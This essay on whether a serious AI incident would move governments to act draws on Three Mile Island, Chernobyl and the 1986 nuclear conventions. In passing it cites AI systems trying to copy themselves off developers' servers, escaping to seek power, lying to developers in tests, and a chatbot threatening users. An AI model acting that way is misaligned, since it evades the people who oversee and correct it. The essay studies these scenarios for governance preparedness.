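# Whether an AI warning shot would produce decisive government action

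## The assumption that a serious AI incident would move governments

In writing about AI risk, a warning shot is an event that shows a larger danger is real while leaving time to prevent it. People who work on AI governance (the laws and institutions that steer how companies and states build AI) use the phrase for an incident that hurts some people, or nearly does, and so persuades governments that something much worse could follow. Many of them expect such an incident to bring about the decisive action that years of argument have not. Decisive action here means binding government measures that address the cause of the danger, take effect while it can still be controlled, and last.

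That expectation is about how governments behave, so we can test it against history. Governments have faced nuclear accidents, a hole in the ozone layer, terrorist attacks, a banking collapse, a pandemic and large cyberattacks, and in 2026 they began to face cases involving AI.

### Harm, near misses and demonstrations

People apply the term "warning shot" to three different things. The plainest is actual harm, where people die or lose money or a service they rely on. In late 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of lawmakers that AI tools had enabled a cyberattack that hobbled the Department for Work and Pensions, the Associated Press reported in *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The second is a near miss, where something goes wrong but the damage does not follow, as when an AI system tries and fails to copy itself off its developer's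 servers. The third is a demonstrated capability, where a test or a product launch shows, without any accident, that AI can now do something dangerous, and people are alarmed by what might happen next.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, list candidates of each kind: a small disaster, an AI that attempts some harmful action and fails, AI systems with abilities that matter to national security. Their research agenda comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants a worldwide halt to work on frontier models, the most capable AI models in existence. One event can also belong to two kinds. The July 2026 attack on the model-hosting company Hugging Face, the subject of Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026), was both a real break-in and a display of what AI agents can do. (An AI agent pursues a task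 over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a command line.)

Some kinds of warning shot are easier to dispute than others. Few people dispute a death toll, though they may dispute its cause. After a near miss, anyone can argue that the safeguards worked. A demonstrated capability probably comes earliest and so leaves the most time to act, but people have to infer from a test result a harm that nobody has seen.

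### From an incident to a law

Six things have to happen before a warning shot leads to decisive action.

1. The event occurs in time, while governments can still prevent the larger danger.
2. The public and policymakers notice it.
3. They blame AI for it.
4. They respond by restraining AI development, and not by investing more in it.
5. Somebody has a workable proposal ready.
6. Governments turn the proposal into binding measures.

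If, for illustration, each of the six steps has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole chain succeeds about 26% of the time (0.8⁶). At 90% a step, it succeeds 53% of the time. Nobody has measured the real figures, and a big enough shock would raise several of them at once, but someone can be fairly confident of every step and still have no good reason to count on the outcome.

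The timing of an event also affects what people conclude from it. *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a superintelligence, an AI far beyond humans at every mental task, would not launch a clumsy attack that people could stop. Any disaster that humanity survives would therefore come from a much weaker system, and officials could blame that system alone.

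Regulators may never learn of a serious near miss. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents", but three of the four categories in those laws require actual harm, as LawAI, a legal research institute, pointed out after the Hugging Face attack.

The fourth step may be the weakest. In their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a terrorist using AI to make a bioweapon, after which AI companies say that the world urgently needs better AI for pandemic defence. Warnings can also work as advertising. The historian Lee Vinsel's term "criti-hype" describes criticism that accepts an industry's grandest claims about its own power, and a Lawfare essay applies it to OpenAI's handling of the Hugging Face attack. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a formal model in which a warning shot can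 speed up the race between developers.

The properties in the table below help to predict which events would get through.

| Property | What it requires | How an event can lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Timely | It comes before the chance of prevention has gone | A terrible pandemic absorbs every government while AI development carries on |
| Visceral | People feel it and do not merely read about it | A technically brilliant attack causes a short power cut in a distant country |
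| Sudden | The harm arrives within a short period | Attacks get slightly worse each month and people adjust |
| Unexpected | It contradicts what its audience believed | After decades of hacking stories, one more surprises few people |
| Attributed to AI | People believe AI caused it, rightly or wrongly | After a robot kills, the public blames the police force that used it |
| Provokes backlash | People turn against further AI development | Generals see AI win battles and ask for more of it |
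| Response available | A worked-out policy has well-placed advocates | Officials pick whatever is easiest |

Some of these factors conflict. A more severe event is more visceral, but it probably takes a more capable AI to cause it, which leaves less time to act. Experts who spend years describing a coming disaster make a response available, but they also make the event less surprising. Surprise also depends on the audience. *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an August 2026 essay, observes that little about the Hugging Face attack was new and asks why it still had an impact.

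### Plans that need the chain to hold

Barnett and Scher want governments to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means of stopping dangerous AI development worldwide. Governments would use it "if and when there is sufficient political will". Barnett and Scher say that humanity could choose to halt before it faces a disaster. But they call winning over key decision makers the most difficult hurdle, and a warning shot is one of the few ways they describe of doing so. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from MIRI, also depends on political will, which it concedes does not yet exist.

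People with much milder aims also need an incident to lead to government action. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, advise governments to avoid overregulating now while they build the capacity to regulate competently if and when it becomes clear that they must. This advice depends on something making that clear early enough to be useful. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a system modelled on those in nuclear power and aviation. Developers decide beforehand what counts as an incident and report incidents promptly, and a government agency contains each one and then strengthens defences against the next. This system would require less political action on the day of an incident, but governments would have to set it up first.

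The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a detailed scenario in which decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The scenario depends on that action, whatever prompts it.

### Focusing events and policy windows

Political scientists studied focusing events long before anyone applied the idea to AI. A focusing event is a sudden, harmful event that draws attention to a problem. Thomas Birkland, who did much of the work on the idea, stressed that the public and policymakers learn of the event at nearly the same time, so officials and industry lose their usual chance to manage the issue quietly. Researchers have tested statistically how often focusing events change laws.

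The standard account of what happens after an incident is John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), which describes three streams that run mostly independently. In the first, people come to see some condition as a problem. In the second, specialists draft and trade proposals, often for years and often with no particular crisis in mind. The third is politics, which includes elections, the public mood and the strength of organised interests. A policy window is a short period when a recognised problem, a ready proposal and favourable politics coincide, so that major change can pass. An accident can open a window, which closes when attention moves on or when officials have done enough to feel they have dealt with the matter.

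On this account, advocates respond to a disaster by attaching proposals they already have to the problem it has made urgent, so a proposal better suited to a different problem may pass. Leong (2026), in *What should the EA community be doing now*, thought that the Hugging Face attack had widened the range of ideas people would discuss. He said nobody should expect this openness to last, since it had not lasted after the launch of ChatGPT.

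### The dispute over waiting

Few writers on AI risk recommend sitting still until something terrible happens. The real disagreement is about how much to stake on an incident.

Barnett and Scher think that an emergency, such as an AI that escapes its developers and tries to gain power, could spur serious efforts to halt development, provided humanity survives it. They want emergency plans to contain the incident and then change the rules for advanced AI, instead of just fixing one fault. They also ask whether researchers could stage safe demonstrations that would be persuasive before an emergency happens.

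In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) examined what a government would need to respond to an AI crisis. For example, if an unreleased frontier model copied itself onto rented cloud computers, who would detect it, which agency would take charge and which legal powers could stop it? A planner can ask these questions without estimating how likely the scenario is. The team identified 65 critical government capabilities and rated 13 of them against a library of scenarios. In the vast majority of cases, they judged that a government could not use the capability in time without specific preparation. Some scenarios in which people lose control of an AI required as many as 12 of the 13, with no substitutes, so the response would fail if any one were missing. These are the team's own ratings, with at most two per capability, and they treat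 the numbers as tentative. The general point seems clearly right, since any emergency service has to be set up before the emergency.

Opponents of waiting for a warning shot object on moral grounds that hoping for one means hoping that people get hurt. They also argue that the first reports might mention a power failure or a bad software update, and that much of the public would have settled on another explanation by the time investigators traced the fault to an AI. Only people who already understood the danger would recognise the event as a warning, so advocates would need to explain the danger beforehand, just as they would if no warning shot ever came. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* adds that AI systems have already lied to their developers and tried to escape in laboratory tests, and that the world mostly ignored it. It also cites the response to COVID-19 as a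 reason for pessimism, though others dispute that reading.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, point to tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985 as cases where calls for stronger evidence helped industries delay regulation. They want the first AI rules to make companies and regulators look for evidence of risk, and do not argue that governments should regulate without it.

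The essayist Gwern Branwen criticizes the concept of a warning shot in *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?*, using the example of Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that threatened users in 2023. Some people saw an early case of an AI manipulating humans, while others saw a bug that Microsoft could easily patch, and soon a joke. Branwen argues that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". By definition nothing terrible happened, so anyone can say that the danger was overblown, and a promise to worry once there is a warning shot doesn't specify what evidence would be convincing. People disagree in the same way about Cold War near misses, which some take as proof that the world was lucky and others as proof that nuclear war was never going to happen. Branwen connects this to "normalization of deviance", the habit of accepting faults because they have not yet caused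 an accident.

This is a strong objection to relying on near misses and demonstrated capabilities. It is weaker against actual harm, because Branwen reserves the term for events without victims and does not show that governments would ignore a small AI disaster. Even after such a disaster, people would have to infer that something worse will happen, and some would barely change their minds. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues brought together people who disagreed about AI risk and asked what would change their views. The sceptics put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1%. They thought a series of incidents that killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion of damage would raise it to 0.25%. That is a very small increase for so many deaths, although people predict their own reactions badly and ministers may react differently from sceptical forecasters.

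One way out of the circle is to agree beforehand what an event would mean. Some AI developers have adopted "if-then commitments", under which they must take a specified safety measure if a model's dangerous capabilities pass a set threshold. These commitments help only if people accept that a model has crossed the threshold. Mengesha and colleagues note that thresholds differ substantially between developers and that outsiders have no reliable way to check them.

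Some opponents of waiting for a warning shot also think that industrial accidents and terrorist attacks are the wrong precedents for predicting how governments would respond to AI. Politicians could mostly wait for those disasters before acting, because their own lives were not clearly at stake. In their critics' view, a single AI incident could kill everyone, including politicians, perhaps with no smaller disaster beforehand. Leaders who understood that would treat AI as they treat a possible war with a rival power. Nuclear weapons would then be a better precedent, because governments understood what an atomic bomb could do before anyone had detonated one.

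If this is right, governments may not need a warning shot. But it requires leaders to believe in the danger, which is in dispute. Burnham said that AI had reached a tipping point, while the US president, Donald Trump, dismissed the need for international guardrails, according to the Associated Press. The nuclear precedent is not very comforting either. American and Soviet leaders understood the bomb and said they wanted disarmament, but they still built tens of thousands of warheads.

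### Five questions for every case

Historians can fall into Branwen's circle too. Anyone who counts only the events that led to action will find that warning shots always work, so the cases have to include failures, and the successes need as much checking as the failures. Five questions make the cases comparable.

The speed of a government's response is measured by its response lag, the time from the event, or from the first clear sign of it, until a binding measure is in force. Speeches, inquiries and voluntary pledges do not count.

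A government responding to an incident can address the cause of the danger, a symptom, or something it already wanted to deal with. For AI, the cause may be hard to find. After the Apollo 1 fire killed three astronauts in 1967, NASA's engineers worked out the probable causes and changed the spacecraft. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their supplement that AI developers cannot do the equivalent, because they grow their systems through training and do not understand what happens inside them.

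Sometimes a government can act under existing law, and sometimes the legislature has to pass a new one. An emergency power lets an executive act at once, without the usual legislation, consultation or court review. Emergency action is quick but easier to misuse or reverse.

What condition were the institutions in? The same legal power means little in an agency without staff, money or technical knowledge.

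How long did the change last? Some measures expire, some lose their funding, and some survive on paper after regulators have stopped enforcing them.

### Why speed matters more for AI

AI models change a lot in the time a legislature takes to debate them, while reactor designs and banks usually do not. The best-known measure of the pace of AI progress is the "time horizon" from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, and 89 days since 2024. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a commentary on that release, puts recent growth at tenfold a year, or a doubling about every 110 days.

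The table turns these rates into growth during a response lag, on the assumption that the trend holds.

| Doubling time | Growth in six months | Growth in one year | Growth in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 2 times | 4 times | 13 times |
| 110 days | 3 times | 10 times | 100 times |
| 89 days | 4 times | 17 times | 295 times |

There are some reasons to doubt the last column. The commentary itself predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up a sizeable share of spending on computing. METR's tests are also becoming too easy for the best models. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the expanded set of tasks as nearly saturated and mentions a correction to a modelling error. METR's running page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, describes measurements above 16 hours as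 unreliable with the current tasks and warns that METR may measure some models late or skip them. A longer time horizon also does not necessarily mean more danger, because a model that finishes a day's programming half the time may be no better at escaping its developer.

Even the slowest of the three rates is fast compared with legislation, though, and it could rise. In an intelligence explosion, AI systems would take over AI research and speed up their own improvement. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) argues that this would leave less time to adapt, and recommends that governments write and maintain emergency plans in advance for labour-market shocks, geopolitical instability and loss of control.

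## Three Mile Island, 1979

A warning shot was as likely to lead to decisive government action at Three Mile Island as anywhere. A reactor in Pennsylvania partly melted, nobody died, and television covered the accident nationwide. The United States also already had a specialised regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and no reactor could run without its licence.

### What failed, and who knew

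Unit 2 was almost brand new, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Three Mile Island Accident*. In this type of reactor, water under high pressure carries heat from the core to steam generators, where water in a separate loop boils into steam that drives the turbine. At about 4 a.m. on Wednesday 28 March 1979, the pumps feeding that separate loop stopped. Pressure in the reactor rose, a relief valve opened, and within seconds the control rods dropped and ended the chain reaction. The fuel still needed water, because it keeps giving off heat for a long time after a shutdown.

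The relief valve should then have closed, but it stuck open. A light in the control room went out when the valve received the signal to close, and the operators took this to mean that it had closed. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours. Emergency pumps started automatically to replace it, but the operators cut them back because a gauge reading led them to think the system held too much water, and they had been trained to avoid overfilling it. More than 100 alarms were going off. By the time somebody closed a backup valve, at about 6:20, the damage was well under way. Around half the core melted, which engineers learned only years later, when they got a camera inside.

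The owner, Metropolitan Edison, declared a general emergency at 7:24 a.m. and assured reporters that the accident was not serious. One of its spokesmen said there was no risk of a meltdown. Pennsylvania's lieutenant governor, William Scranton, repeated the reassurances that morning, but in the afternoon he told the press that the situation was more complex than the company had led the state to believe. Shortly before 2 p.m., hydrogen had burned inside the containment building. People in the control room heard a thud and their instruments recorded a pressure spike, but they attributed both to an electrical fault. NRC headquarters did not understand what the signs meant until Friday.

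### The evacuation advice and the bubble

On Friday morning a helicopter crew measured 1,200 millirem an hour directly above the plant's vent stack (a chest X-ray gives a few millirem). An official at NRC headquarters had just estimated that a certain kind of release would produce the same dose rate at ground level outside the plant. His colleagues heard the helicopter reading, assumed it confirmed his estimate, and advised the state to evacuate people up to ten miles downwind.

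The governor, Dick Thornburgh, telephoned the NRC's chairman, Joseph Hendrie, who said no evacuation was necessary. Thornburgh asked everybody within ten miles to stay indoors. Around midday, after speaking to Hendrie again, he advised pregnant women and preschool children within five miles to leave, and closed the local schools. In a transcript of the NRC's deliberations that day, Hendrie compares himself and Thornburgh to "a couple of blind men staggering around making decisions".

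President Jimmy Carter sent Harold Denton, a senior NRC engineer, to the site that afternoon, which finally gave the public one official who could explain what was happening. The worst scare came later, over a bubble of hydrogen that had formed in the top of the reactor vessel when hot metal around the fuel reacted with steam. NRC staff in Washington calculated that radiation was splitting water into hydrogen and oxygen, and that the mixture could explode within days. On Saturday evening a wire service reported the danger. By then, state and county officials, who had plans for evacuating five miles at most, were trying to work out how to move some 650,000 people living within 20 miles.

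The calculation was wrong because the water already held so much dissolved hydrogen that any oxygen recombined with it almost at once. Engineers at the site had doubted the danger, and by Sunday afternoon, when Carter toured the plant, they had good grounds for ruling it out. The NRC made little effort to tell the public about its mistake.

A survey for the NRC later estimated that about 144,000 people, nearly two in five of those living within 15 miles, had left their homes. Thornburgh's advice applied to only a few thousand of them. Many of the others who left said the conflicting information had helped persuade them to go. Thornburgh withdrew the advice on 9 April.

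The NRC therefore contributed to what went wrong that week. J. Samuel Walker tells much of this story in *Three Mile Island* (2004). He was the agency's historian and grew up about 20 miles from the plant. He states that the NRC placed no restrictions on the book.

### Acting under existing law

The NRC took its first binding measures in May 1979, roughly six weeks after the accident. It ordered the other operating reactors from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, to stay out of service until their owners had changed equipment, procedures and training. This required no new law because the agency already had power over each plant's licence. In July it ordered the undamaged Unit 1 at Three Mile Island to stay shut, and Unit 1 did not restart until October 1985.

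The NRC also stopped licensing new plants. In February 1980 it again let a finished plant load fuel and test at low power, and in August 1980 it issued its first full-power licence since the accident. Most of the country's roughly 70 working reactors kept running throughout the pause.

### What the Kemeny Commission found

Carter set up a twelve-member commission of inquiry two weeks after the accident, under John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. It reported on 30 October 1979. The commissioners concluded that equipment failures had started the accident and that the operators' mistakes had made it serious. If the operators had left the emergency pumps alone, it would have been a minor incident. The commissioners also blamed training that had taught the operators to handle one failure at a time, confusing written procedures, and a control room badly laid out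 for an emergency.

The most damaging finding was about a near miss in September 1977, when the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and operators also cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was at low power and suffered no damage. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox realised how much worse it could have been, and 13 months before Three Mile Island he wrote a memo urging the company to give operators clear instructions, but no new instructions went out. An NRC inspector also raised concerns about Davis-Besse, with little more success. Specialists had understood a near miss that closely matched the later accident, but nothing changed, which supports Gwern Branwen's pessimism about near misses.

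According to the Kemeny Commission, the neglect arose because people in the industry and the NRC had come to believe that the plants were safe enough and that safety was mostly a matter of equipment. The NRC had concentrated on very large pipe breaks and paid less attention to small leaks, which were more likely. The commission concluded that the NRC, as it then stood, could not ensure an acceptable level of safety, and recommended replacing the NRC's five commissioners with a single administrator.

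The twelve commissioners did not agree on whether to stop building reactors, and a proposal to halt new construction permits failed to win a majority. The printed record of a U.S. congressional hearing with Kemeny and seven of his colleagues included a joint supplemental statement from six commissioners as well as individual ones. In *Assesment of J. Kemeny's Report from Pres. Commission on Accident at TMI*, the consumer campaigner Nader complained that the commissioners had written their report to avoid clear answers. He cited the bipartisan praise from Congress and the nuclear industry's relief as evidence. The industry's relief doesn't show that the findings were wrong, but Nader had a point about the remedy, because the commissioners had called the regulator unfit and then left it in charge of the country's reactors.

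### Which measures reached the causes

In May 1980 the NRC published an action plan of well over a hundred items, and that autumn it told plant owners in detail which ones they had to carry out. It had already imposed the most urgent changes. The table matches the main measures to the causes the commission identified.

| Cause | Main measures | Did they address it? |
|---|---|---|
| Operators could not diagnose several failures at once | An engineering adviser on each shift, from 1980; more training on simulators; a general training rule in 1993 | Yes, but parts of it took many years |
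| The control room misled them | A direct indicator of the relief valve's position, from 1980; reviews of control-room design during the 1980s | Yes |
| Nobody passed on the warning from Davis-Besse | A new NRC office to study operating experience; a similar industry programme | Yes |
| Emergency plans covered too small an area | Federal approval of plans for a ten-mile zone, from November 1980 | Yes |
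| The NRC lacked leadership and had grown complacent | A 1980 reorganisation that gave the chairman more authority | Partly |

The emergency-planning rule took 19 months from the accident, which is fast for a major regulation. In December 1978, a task force of the NRC and the Environmental Protection Agency had recommended planning for a zone of about ten miles, so officials already had a worked-out proposal when the problem became urgent. This helped, as Kingdon's account of policy windows would predict.

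Training requirements took longer to become binding. In 1982 Congress directed the NRC to write regulations or other guidance on training for plant staff. The agency issued a policy statement that relied on the industry's own programme, and in 1990 a federal appeals court ruled that this did not satisfy the law. The binding rule came in 1993, 14 years after the accident. Operators' training had improved a great deal by then, so the delay probably mattered less than its length suggests. If only binding measures count, the response lag ranges from six weeks to 14 years, depending on the measure.

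Carter rejected the recommendation for a single administrator. Devanney argues in *TMI Lessons* that even this recommendation missed the point, because redrawing the organisation chart and moving staff into one building could not alter the NRC's incentives. In his view, those incentives gave the NRC no reason to weigh safety against society's need for cheap, clean electricity, so the reforms were never fundamental. He seems right about the incentives but too harsh on the reforms as a whole. A valve indicator and better operator training directly address what caused the core to melt, whatever the regulator's incentives are.

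The NRC's *Three Mile Island Accident* states that the changes "significantly enhanced U.S. reactor safety". An agency is not the best judge of its own reforms, and some NRC staff were less sure at the time. In 1981 senior NRC managers surveyed people at plants and in the agency's offices. They reported that new requirements were arriving so fast that the requirements themselves might be creating a safety problem.

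### An inspection body owned by the industry

In December 1979 the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams visit every American nuclear plant, compare it with the best practice elsewhere, and give it a grade. INPO keeps the grades from the public but announces them at a meeting of the utilities' chief executives. A utility that runs a poor plant has to explain itself to its peers and may pay more for insurance.

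*Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by the political scientist Joseph Rees, attributes INPO's success to the utilities' dependence on one another. After 1979 each utility believed that an accident at any plant could end the whole industry, so each had a strong reason to care how badly the others were run. INPO's inspectors often came from the industry and knew more about running plants than the NRC's did.

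INPO could not make anyone obey, however. At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, it criticised the management for years without getting the changes it wanted. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then pressed the utility's directors until its top managers left. Rees concluded that the institute depended on the NRC standing behind it. That makes INPO a poor example of an industry regulating itself in place of the state. (Operators in other countries copied the model after Chernobyl, when they formed the World Association of Nuclear Operators.)

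### Did the United States overreact?

The radiation did very little harm. The NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* describes the releases as small, with no detectable health effects on workers or the public. The average dose to people in the region was about one millirem. The World Nuclear Association, which represents the industry, goes further and claims that nobody nearby received a dose above background levels. A few researchers disagree. The epidemiologist Steve Wing and colleagues argued in 1997 that the official dose estimates were too low and that cancer had increased downwind, but other teams studying the same population have mostly not found a convincing link. Kemeny's commissioners thought the main health effect was mental distress.

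In hindsight, nobody needed to leave, but that does not mean Thornburgh was wrong to advise some people to go. The only experts available gave him contradictory advice, and none of them understood the condition of the damaged reactor. He chose a limited measure for those most sensitive to radiation.

The more serious charge is that the response crippled nuclear power and that people died from the coal smoke that followed. Reactor orders had already collapsed before the accident. Utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973, 28 in 1974 and 13 in the four years from 1975 to 1978, then none for decades. They had also cancelled more than 40 reactors before the accident, and they cancelled more than 50 in the next six years, including many they had already spent large sums on. Electricity demand had grown by about 7% a year until the 1973 oil shock and much more slowly afterwards, and borrowing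 had become very expensive.

The collapse in reactor orders began in 1975, so the accident in March 1979 cannot have caused it. The accident could still have prevented a recovery or ended projects that would otherwise have survived, and construction costs are the best evidence of whether it did. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office published average costs for American reactors by the year construction began, in 2006 dollars and excluding interest.

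| Construction began | Cost per kilowatt | Overrun on the original estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1966–67 | about $1,300 | 109% |
| 1970–71 | about $2,900 | 248% |
| 1974–75 | about $4,800 | 281% |

Most reactors in the first group were finished before the accident, yet cost twice what their builders expected. Many in the last group were half-built in 1979, and their owners had to make expensive changes to completed work. These figures fit a trend of cost overruns that was well established before Three Mile Island and that the response to the accident made worse. We can't tell from them how much worse, because reactor designs were also getting larger and more complicated.

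The new rules helped keep at least one plant from opening. The Shoreham reactor on Long Island needed an approved evacuation plan, but in 1983 Suffolk County decided that no safe evacuation was possible and refused to take part in a plan. In 1989 the owner, having spent about $6 billion, agreed to close the plant before it had operated commercially. The emergency-planning rule was a sensible response to the confusion of 1979, but it also gave local opponents nearly a veto.

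Coal power in Europe causes roughly 25 deaths from air pollution per terawatt-hour of electricity, according to a 2007 estimate by Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson. A 1,000-megawatt reactor running 60% of the time, about the American average around 1980, produces 5.3 terawatt-hours a year. If the European figure applied, replacing that reactor with coal would cause about 130 deaths a year. For dozens of reactors over several decades, the total could reach tens of thousands.

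But that calculation holds only for reactors that utilities would have finished without the accident and that coal actually replaced. Utilities also cancelled coal plants in these years because they needed fewer new plants of any kind. The best-known estimates do not isolate the accident's effect. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen calculated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.84 million deaths worldwide between 1971 and 2009, but that measures the benefit of plants that did run. Peter Lang estimated in 2017 that up to 9.5 million deaths would have been avoided if nuclear power had continued to spread and get cheaper as it did in its early years. He dates the reversal to the late 1960s, more than a decade before the accident.

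Edson Severnini's 2017 study is narrower and more convincing. The Tennessee Valley Authority shut two large nuclear plants in 1985, during the stricter scrutiny that followed Three Mile Island. Severnini found that coal replaced their output almost one for one, and that average birth weight fell by about 5% where coal burning increased most. Replacing nuclear power with coal can therefore do harm, but it is hard to call the shutdowns an overreaction, because the authority's nuclear programme had serious safety problems.

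Defenders of the response also point to how well the plants ran later. American reactors produced about 56% of their maximum output in 1980 and about 88% in 2000. Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from roughly seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two by 1990. The World Nuclear Association describes Unit 1 at Three Mile Island as one of the country's best-performing reactors until it closed in 2019. The reforms were not the only cause of these improvements. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found in 2012 that selling plants to specialist companies in deregulated markets had raised output by about 10%. The drop in emergency shutdowns mostly came before those sales, so it is better evidence that the reforms worked.

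Most of the changes have lasted. INPO still inspects plants, and the ten-mile zone remains the standard for large reactors. The NRC and plant owners have been less consistently vigilant. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, the plant that had the near miss in 1977, discovered that acid had eaten almost through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The NRC had let the plant put off an inspection that would have found the damage sooner, and the agency's inspector general concluded that the cost to the owner had influenced the decision.

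### Reading the accident as a precedent for AI

People in AI governance have used Three Mile Island to argue that an AI warning shot could move the public quickly. Before the accident, about 60% of Americans supported building more nuclear plants and 30% opposed it. Just afterwards, support and opposition were each around 45%. The accident killed no one, yet it attracted far more attention than earlier American reactor accidents that had killed people.

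The reaction to the accident has been attributed partly to the circumstances in which it happened. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a near-meltdown and a corporate cover-up, had opened less than two weeks earlier, and reporters constantly compared the two. In its first week, the accident took up 40% of the television networks' evening news. The public already distrusted the industry, and the company's false reassurances made this worse. Technical ignorance did not make people calmer. In a New York Times poll, 36% of respondents wrongly thought a mushroom cloud was possible. Voters might likewise come to fear AI without understanding how it could go wrong.

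Proponents of the same argument are gloomier about policy. They think the NRC's reforms were mostly ineffective and that INPO was the real improvement, because the industry had technical knowledge that the regulator lacked. They therefore advise people worried about AI to prepare specific proposals, find allies in larger movements, encourage realistic fiction about AI, and perhaps try to influence developers before governments. They consider one accident fairly weak evidence, and say their probabilities come more from their prior beliefs than from Three Mile Island.

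The argument about public opinion is reasonably sound, at least as proof that such a swing can happen. The advice to work through developers calls for more caution. Utilities in 1979 did not compete for each other's customers, so they lost little by sharing what they knew, and they believed that another meltdown would ruin them all. AI companies compete directly, and might see a rival's accident as an opportunity.

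## Chernobyl and the ozone hole, 1985 to 1987

Three Mile Island changed American rules but led to no treaty. The accident did no harm outside the United States, and other governments mostly sent observers, read the American reports and reviewed their own plants. Seven years later, the explosion at Chernobyl led to two international conventions within five months. The next year, governments meeting in Montreal agreed to limit the chemicals that destroy ozone. People who argue that a shock can bring fast international action cite Chernobyl and the ozone hole most often.

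### The explosion and the silence

On the night of 25 April 1986, operators at Unit 4 of the Chernobyl plant in Soviet Ukraine were testing whether a slowing turbine could supply the plant with power until the diesel generators started. The reactor's output fell much too low, so they pulled out most of the control rods to raise it. They had also switched off several safety systems. The reactor was an RBMK, a Soviet design in which the chain reaction could speed up when the cooling water boiled. At 1:24 a.m. its power surged to perhaps a hundred times the normal level, and explosions tore the building open. The operators had just dropped the rods back in, which probably made the surge worse because of a flaw in the rods' design.

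Soviet specialists already knew about that flaw. David Fischer, a former senior official of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), writes in his 1997 book on the agency that accidents at Leningrad in 1975 and at Chernobyl's Unit 1 in 1982 had exposed major weaknesses in RBMK reactors. Engineers found the fault in the rods at a Lithuanian plant in 1983. The Soviet authorities did little or nothing in response, as had happened in the United States after the near miss at Davis-Besse.

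The Soviet government evacuated the nearest town on 27 April but told other countries nothing. On the morning of 28 April, radiation alarms went off at Forsmark, a Swedish nuclear plant more than 1,000 kilometres away, where the staff first suspected their own reactors. Swedish officials pressed Moscow for an explanation, and that evening the Soviet Union admitted in a few sentences that an accident had happened. It gave a full account only in late August.

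Thirty people died within about three months, 28 of them from radiation sickness, and the authorities evacuated some 116,000 people in 1986. Fallout reached most of Europe. Governments set such different limits for contaminated food that, according to Fischer, one country might reject strawberries that another considered safe.

### What the two conventions require

Hans Blix, the head of the IAEA, went to Moscow in early May. On 21 May the agency's board called for experts to draft two agreements, and specialists from 62 countries did so in Vienna between 21 July and 15 August. The agency's General Conference adopted both on 26 September, five months after the explosion. Fischer calls this a speed record for agreements between governments. The notification convention came into force on 27 October, six months after the explosion. It could take effect so quickly because it needed the consent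 of only three states, and at first it bound only those that had consented.

The experts could build on earlier work. The IAEA had issued guidelines on emergency assistance in 1984 and on reporting cross-border releases in 1985, according to Watanabe, in *Multilateral conventions* (1987), and European countries had been signing two-way agreements on the subject since 1977. After Three Mile Island the agency had also begun compiling a list of experts who could help in an emergency, so the American accident helped prepare for these two treaties even though it had produced none of its own.

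The first convention, the *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986), requires a state to "forthwith notify" the countries that an accident may affect, giving its nature, time and location. The state must then promptly supply what it knows about the cause, the radioactive release, the weather and the protective measures it is taking. It must also keep a contact point open at all hours. The duty to notify applies only if radioactive material has crossed or may cross a border in amounts that could matter for safety in another state.

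Negotiators disagreed about that threshold, according to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986). Italy's expert objected that the country where the accident happened would decide for itself whether the conditions applied. He wanted states to report any significant release, even one with no effects abroad. Accidents with nuclear weapons caused more disagreement. The United States opposed any mention of them until the day before the talks ended, then accepted a clause saying that states "may" give notice of other accidents.

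The second convention, which covers help after an accident, requires less. A state that receives a request must promptly reply whether it can assist and on what terms, according to the Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (1986). The state may refuse. States must also tell the IAEA what experts and equipment they could make available. Both conventions let a state opt out of binding dispute settlement, and neither sets a penalty for violations.

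Neither convention has rules on how to design, build or run a reactor. The IAEA's *Draft of a Final Document* (1986), prepared for the same conference, reaffirmed that each country was responsible for the safety of its own nuclear plants. Governments therefore responded very quickly to Soviet secrecy but left the Soviet Union to deal with the cause of the explosion, which is well short of decisive action.

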